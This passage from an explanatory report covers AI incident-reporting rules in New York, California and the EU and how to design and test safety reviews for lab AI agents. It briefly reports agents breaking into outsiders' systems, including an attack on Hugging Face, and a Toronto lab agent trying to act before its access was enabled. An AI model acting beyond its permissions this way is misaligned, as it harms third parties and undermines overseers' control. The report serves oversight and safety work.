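New York's law sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its definition of an incident is almost the same as California's, so it probably wouldn't have covered the attack either. As in California, a report must state whether internal use was involved. Victims can't sue under the act, according to IRMI.

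The EU's reporting duty applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Under the voluntary code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, these companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving such a model within five days. It is unclear whether the duty covers internal research, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part, so a company could argue either that the duty applied or that it didn't.

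None of these laws would have required AISI to report its incident, since it is a British government body that tests other developers' models.

California may soon ask for more. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report any case in which an agent enters an outsider's systems without permission would have covered OpenAI's attack and all four of Anthropic's known incidents. The duty would have applied before anybody was hurt, when a warning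 is most useful to other laboratories.

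## How to design and test a review process

A warning from another laboratory is useful only if someone then rechecks work already under way. A review process therefore has to follow a project from the first sorting of proposals to the recording of near misses. A hypothetical project can illustrate the choices at each stage.

A university chemistry group wants an AI agent to find the best conditions for an oxidation reaction. The agent would control a robot that mixes small samples, a heated shaker and an instrument that analyses the results, and it would work overnight with nobody in the room. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory is more serious than a false sentence from an AI system, because it can damage equipment or create a hazard.

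*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project at the University of Toronto in which an agent chose the order in which to measure 28 small reactions, sent the jobs to the instrument and interpreted the results. A researcher approved limits on the method, the wells and the number of injections, and separately switched on the agent's access. People mixed the chemicals, whereas the invented group wants its agent to do that too.

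### Sorting projects and reviewing them early

A fixed list of dangerous materials and techniques is a quick way to decide which projects get a full review, and two people applying it will usually agree. But it misses new kinds of work, and few lists would include an agent that handles ordinary solvents. The alternative is to ask how badly the project could hurt someone and what would limit the damage, which takes more expertise and causes more arguments. It is probably best to use both methods and fully review any project that either one picks out. The researchers can answer the questions themselves if someone else checks a random sample of the answers that led to a light review.

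How much review an AI agent needs depends mainly on what it can access or control. One reviewer could approve a project whose agent only reads results from the chemistry instrument, but an agent that can heat a flammable solvent at 3 a.m. needs a full review.

The reviewers can meet the group before it buys the robot or wait for a complete plan. A complete plan gives them more to examine, but by then the group has spent its money and will resist large changes. Holding a short early meeting and then a full review takes more time, but is usually worth it for hazardous work. At the early meeting, the reviewers could ask whether the agent needs to control the heater at all.

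### Turning assumptions into tests

Many plans contain a sentence such as "the agent will operate within safe limits", which nobody can check. Reviewers can ask the group to replace it with measurements and limits. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) does this for "self-driving laboratories", where AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The state of the laboratory, x, consists of measurements such as temperatures, pressures and positions. The permitted states are

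C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

where each cᵢ is one rule. If the shaker must stay at or below 40 °C, the rule is c(x) = temperature − 40, which is negative at 35 °C and positive at 45 °C. Software then refuses any command that would make a rule positive. A command can be well formed and still dangerous: "heat to 90 °C" is a valid instruction to the shaker whether or not the plate on it can withstand the pressure. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) applies similar limits to container volumes, shaking speeds and combinations of chemicals, and checks them in a simulated laboratory before anything moves in the real one.

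Rules like these cover only what somebody thought to measure. They cannot limit solvent vapour, for example, in a room with no sensor for it. A limit also needs a definition of what counts towards it. In Toronto, the agent made 11 measurements before the researcher approved the limits, and these did not count towards the maximum.

Narrow limits need more amendments than broad ones, but may hinder the science less than researchers expect. Liu and colleagues replayed the Toronto data with different injection limits. The agent typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection. In the one replay where it could measure all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at its 21st injection.

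Either the group or an outsider still has to run the tests before work starts. Testing by the group takes little effort, while an outsider guards against wishful thinking. For the most dangerous assumptions, an outsider should watch the test once, and software should repeat it before every run. The switch that controlled the Toronto agent's access was tested in practice when the agent tried to submit a measurement before the researcher had enabled it and the software refused. Nobody used the emergency stop during the project, so it could have been tested for the first time in an emergency. The invented group could test its stops by having a technician trigger each one in turn while the agent spends a night mixing plates of water.

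### Stopping, restarting and reviewing again

The plan can leave the decision to stop to whoever is on duty, or it can set conditions that stop the work automatically. A person can recognise a harmless oddity, but may also talk themselves into carrying on when they should stop. Automatic stops are faster, but their main drawback is false alarms. Suppose false alarms ruin ten nights of work a year at $500 each, and a fire would cost $2 million. The automatic stops pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a fire by at least 0.25 percentage points.

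The plan must also define what "stopped" means. *Safe-SDL* borrows the database practice of aborting a failed operation and restoring the earlier state. But a chemist can't unmix two reagents, and cutting the power to a cooling system halfway through a reaction could make things worse. In the invented laboratory, "stopped" should mean that the robot adds no more chemicals but the cooling and ventilation keep running.

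The project leader knows the equipment best but may rush to restart work after a stop to get results, while an outsider is less tempted to hurry but less likely to understand the fault. A reasonable compromise is to let the leader restart after a familiar mechanical fault, such as a blocked pipette, but require an outsider's agreement if the agent did something unexpected. It also helps to decide during the pause what conditions must be met before work restarts. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that AISI had made the changes and could resume most evaluation work. Making the conditions public makes it harder to restart out of impatience, although AISI seems to have judged for itself whether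 it had met them.

An approved project also needs a new review when its assumptions change. Annual review is easy to organise and catches slow drift, but a model can change several times between reviews. Reviews triggered by events come at the right time, provided somebody notices the event. The invented group should have both, with at least these triggers:

- a more capable model;
- a new tool, instrument or chemical for the agent to use;
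- a new partner who supplies equipment or runs part of the work;
- a higher limit on anything the committee restricted;
- an incident at another laboratory with a similar set-up.

"More capable" is hard to define. The committee could require a review for every new model version, which is a clear rule but could mean a review every few weeks. To reduce the number of reviews, it could first run each new version on simulated equipment and call in the reviewers if the model attempts more forbidden actions than the previous version did, or different ones. This test could miss a model that behaves better in simulations than in real laboratories, so a major new model should trigger a review whatever the simulation shows.

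Small changes need a quick route to approval, or people will go around the process. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto limits, the researcher wanted every sample measured and the maximum raised from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went into the project's record without going through the approval step. The extra measurements posed little danger, but the same shortcut would have worked for a dangerous change. Having one reviewer who can answer minor requests within an hour would remove most of the temptation to skip approval.

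### Monitoring and near misses

A person can watch an agent continuously, software can watch it and call someone, or the group can read the log the next morning. Watching all night is expensive and dull, but a problem found in the morning may be found too late to stop. For the invented project, sensors and an on-call chemist are a sensible minimum, with the log as a backup. The longest period without a message from a researcher in Toronto was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

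The group shouldn't count on the agent to notice danger by itself. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that plan and carry out laboratory work, found in March that models were still significantly deficient at interpreting complex laboratory risks. A temperature sensor will work whichever model the group uses, though newer models may be better at interpreting these risks.

The last choice is which events to record as near misses. Software can easily record every blocked command, but most of the entries will be trivial. The Toronto software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests. Eleven involved matters such as a full queue, a busy instrument or a repeated request. A safety committee would want to hear only about the other one, an attempt to act without permission. Software can keep the full list, and people can write a few lines about any event that could have hurt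 someone if one more safeguard had failed.

The costs below are rough guesses for the invented project.

| Step | Cost | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by hazard | Ten minutes, plus the sample checks | Almost everything is "low hazard", and no check has ever changed a rating |
| Review early | Two one-hour meetings | The equipment arrives before the first meeting |
| Write checkable assumptions | A day of the group's time | Different projects submit identical limits |
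| Verify them | Two days to automate, then minutes per run | Nobody has ever broken a condition on purpose to see whether the check fails |
| Set stopping conditions | Perhaps ten lost nights a year | Staff raise the limit after every stop |
| Name who may restart | Hours or days per stop | The approver agrees without opening the log |
| Set triggers for a new review | About an hour per change | The group has changed models three times and the file still names the first |
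| Monitor the work | An on-call rota | Nobody answers a test alert |
| Record near misses | Ten minutes per report | Reports stop, or describe only trivial events |

### The form before and after a useful review

The group's first form might pass in many institutions, since it answers nearly every question.

| Question | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | "Chemical exposure, fire and equipment damage. Standard precautions apply." | The agent could combine chemicals that react violently, or keep adding one because a blocked pipette gives a false reading. |
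| What may the agent do? | "Operate the equipment within safe limits." | Mix six listed oxidants with one starting material, at most 0.2 ml per sample and 40 samples a night, at room temperature. It has no control over the heater. |
| How do you know? | "The control software prevents unsafe commands." | Before each run, a script sends five forbidden commands to the controller in test mode. The run starts only if the controller refuses all five. |
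| What can the agent connect to? | "The control computer is isolated." | The script also tries an outside address and two neighbouring instruments. All three attempts must fail. |
| When does work stop? | "An emergency stop is available." | If ventilation drops, a sample passes 35 °C or the controller refuses three commands in an hour. A technician tests each stop monthly with water. |
| Who may restart it? | (blank) | The project leader after a known mechanical fault. The department's safety officer after anything else, once she has read the log. |
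| What needs a new review? | "Major changes." | A new model version, chemical, instrument or partner, or more than 40 samples a night. |

The best change is taking control of the heater away from the agent. The reviewers only had to ask whether the first experiments needed a heater, not predict how the agent might misuse it. The group will learn nothing about temperature for now, but can ask for the heater back once the agent has worked safely for some time. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, similarly advises organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

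### Planting known faults

The second form looks much safer, but an institution needs to know whether its reviewers regularly produce such improvements. It can find out with a planted-fault test, in which a coordinator outside the committee submits plans with deliberate faults among the ordinary ones. One plan might state that the control computer is offline but list the manufacturer's remote-support service among the equipment. In another, the emergency stop might be a button in the software that the agent controls. The coordinator withdraws each faulty plan after the reviewers decide, so that nobody carries it out.

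If the reviewers find 12 of 20 faults, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. This interval is narrow enough to reject a claim that they catch nearly everything, but too wide to detect most improvements. If they found 16 of 20 after extra training, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the training had no effect (p = 0.30). Confirming a rise from 60% to 80% would take about 80 faults in each round.

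The kinds of faults reviewers miss are often more useful to know than the detection rate. If six of the eight missed faults concern computer networks, the committee needs a member who understands them. The coordinator should also submit some sound plans, because a committee that objects to everything would find all 20 faults. A fault should count as found only if the reviewers ask for a change that would remove it. Reviewers should know that tests will happen during the year, but not when, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals.

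If the committee finds 60% of faults and research groups correct 80% of those, review removes 48% of all faults, assuming real faults are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

An institution can also estimate how many faults reviewers miss in real plans by having two reviewers read the same plans separately. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10 and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This assumes that the two work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Two chemists may both overlook the same network fault, which would make the estimate too low.

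### Comparing departments and levels of review

To learn whether the new process reduces incidents, a university could introduce it in departments in random order. With twelve departments, three could start each term. In the second term, the university could compare incidents in the six departments that have the process with incidents in the six still waiting. Every department would have the process by the fourth term, so this is easier to accept than leaving half of them out permanently. Where the law already requires review, the university can stagger only the additions, such as checks before each run.

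The university needs to start collecting data in all twelve departments before the first one begins review. The measures shouldn't depend only on staff reports. They could include injuries treated by the health service, insurance claims for damaged equipment, and hazards found by visitors who don't know which departments have started. Departments that are waiting may copy good ideas from those that have started, which would hide part of the benefit. Twelve is also a small number, so one bad accident could dominate the result. To include more departments, several universities could share a single random starting order.

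For low-hazard projects, it is more practical to test whether a full review adds anything to a light one. The institution can randomly assign these projects to one reviewer or to the whole committee, and let the single reviewer refer anything that looks dangerous to the committee. Suppose outsiders visit 200 projects from each group three months later, and find an uncontrolled hazard in 12% of those with light review and 10% of those with full review. Light review did 2 percentage points worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points better to 8 points worse. The institution should decide before the trial how much worse a result it would accept in exchange for faster approval, because afterward people will tend to interpret the result as support for what they already wanted.

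The committee should also log every change it requires and classify it as removing a hazard, adding a barrier, adding an instruction or correcting the paperwork. An outside expert can classify the changes without knowing who asked for them. A few months later, someone should check whether each change is in place in the laboratory.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Injuries and damage, with departments starting in random order | Prevention, but only with many departments or several years |
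| Uncontrolled hazards found on visits, light against full review | Probably prevention, if those hazards cause accidents |
| Planted faults found | Reviewers' ability to prevent harm, if groups then fix the faults |
| Required changes that removed a hazard and are in place | Some prevention, but not what the group would have changed anyway |
| Required changes, without further checks | Activity |
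| Plans reviewed, forms completed, days to a decision | Activity |

### Where accountability and prevention conflict

Some features serve both prevention and accountability. An automatic check before each run can stop an unsafe experiment, and its log later shows whether the assumption it tested was true. Signatures, written reasons and published minutes mainly help accountability, while early advice and physical barriers mainly help prevention and work just as well without a record of who suggested them.

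After an accident, the victim's lawyer may ask for the list of hazards and could use a candid entry to argue that the university foresaw the danger and went ahead. If the list omits the hazard, the lawyer could argue instead that a competent group would have thought of it. The university is in the best position if each entry includes either a control or a reason for accepting the risk.

Reviewers can encourage people to list hazards they don't know how to address by accepting "we don't know" as an entry and deciding for themselves what to do about it. The group could also keep an informal working list separate from the formal decision. This may encourage candour, but a university can't promise that a court will never see the list, and the law differs between countries. A lawyer should explain this to staff before they start writing. Before anything goes wrong, the university must also decide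 how long to keep these lists, because discarding them after an accident could look like hiding evidence and may be illegal.

Exact limits cause a similar problem. A group that expects blame for exceeding 40 °C will ask for a limit of 60 °C, which makes a violation less likely but an accident more likely. The committee can reduce this temptation by reviewing the limit first when a violation is reported, and by punishing only concealment or recklessness.

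Reviewers who help redesign an experiment shouldn't investigate it after an accident. A large university can give the two jobs to different people, while a small one could exchange investigators with a neighbouring university. Publishing the detection rate for planted faults gives funders valuable information, but it also gives the committee a reason to choose easy faults. If the university intends to publish the rate, an outside body should therefore choose the faults.

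### Current proposals for AI research

Proposals for AI research differ mainly in who would set the limits and whether anyone could enforce them. In Toronto, a researcher sets limits for one project and software enforces them. This is quick and specific, but the software checks whether an action is authorised, not whether it is chemically dangerous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a hazard assessment before the limits are approved, and a human reviewer could do the most good at that step.

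Government guidance covers more organisations but leaves the choices to them. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, tells leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI to work out how an agent could misuse its access, issue credentials that expire quickly, test emergency shutdowns and apply the lessons of incidents to later tests. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies to develop voluntary practices, which could later inform formal standards. Voluntary practices can change as fast as the technology, but companies can ignore them when they are short of time.

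*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) has more than 100 contributors. Its companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them no more access than necessary and making sure people can interrupt them. The report acknowledges that the evidence for the principles varies considerably. It also argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. If that is right, better accountability would itself prevent some incidents.

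*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own thresholds. But the scale would need to specify when a system must be reclassified, because a new tool can make an AI system more dangerous overnight, whereas a virus usually keeps the same hazard level for years.

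Outside examiners need access, which creates risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, recommends time-limited access and shared definitions of how much of a model testers can see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers auditors employed by the company. They pose less of a security risk than outsiders, but their independence is more doubtful. Frequent audits keep the findings current but take more of the safety staff's time. A company could limit the time spent by auditing when a project changes, because the old findings are most likely to be wrong then, and adding a few random visits in between.
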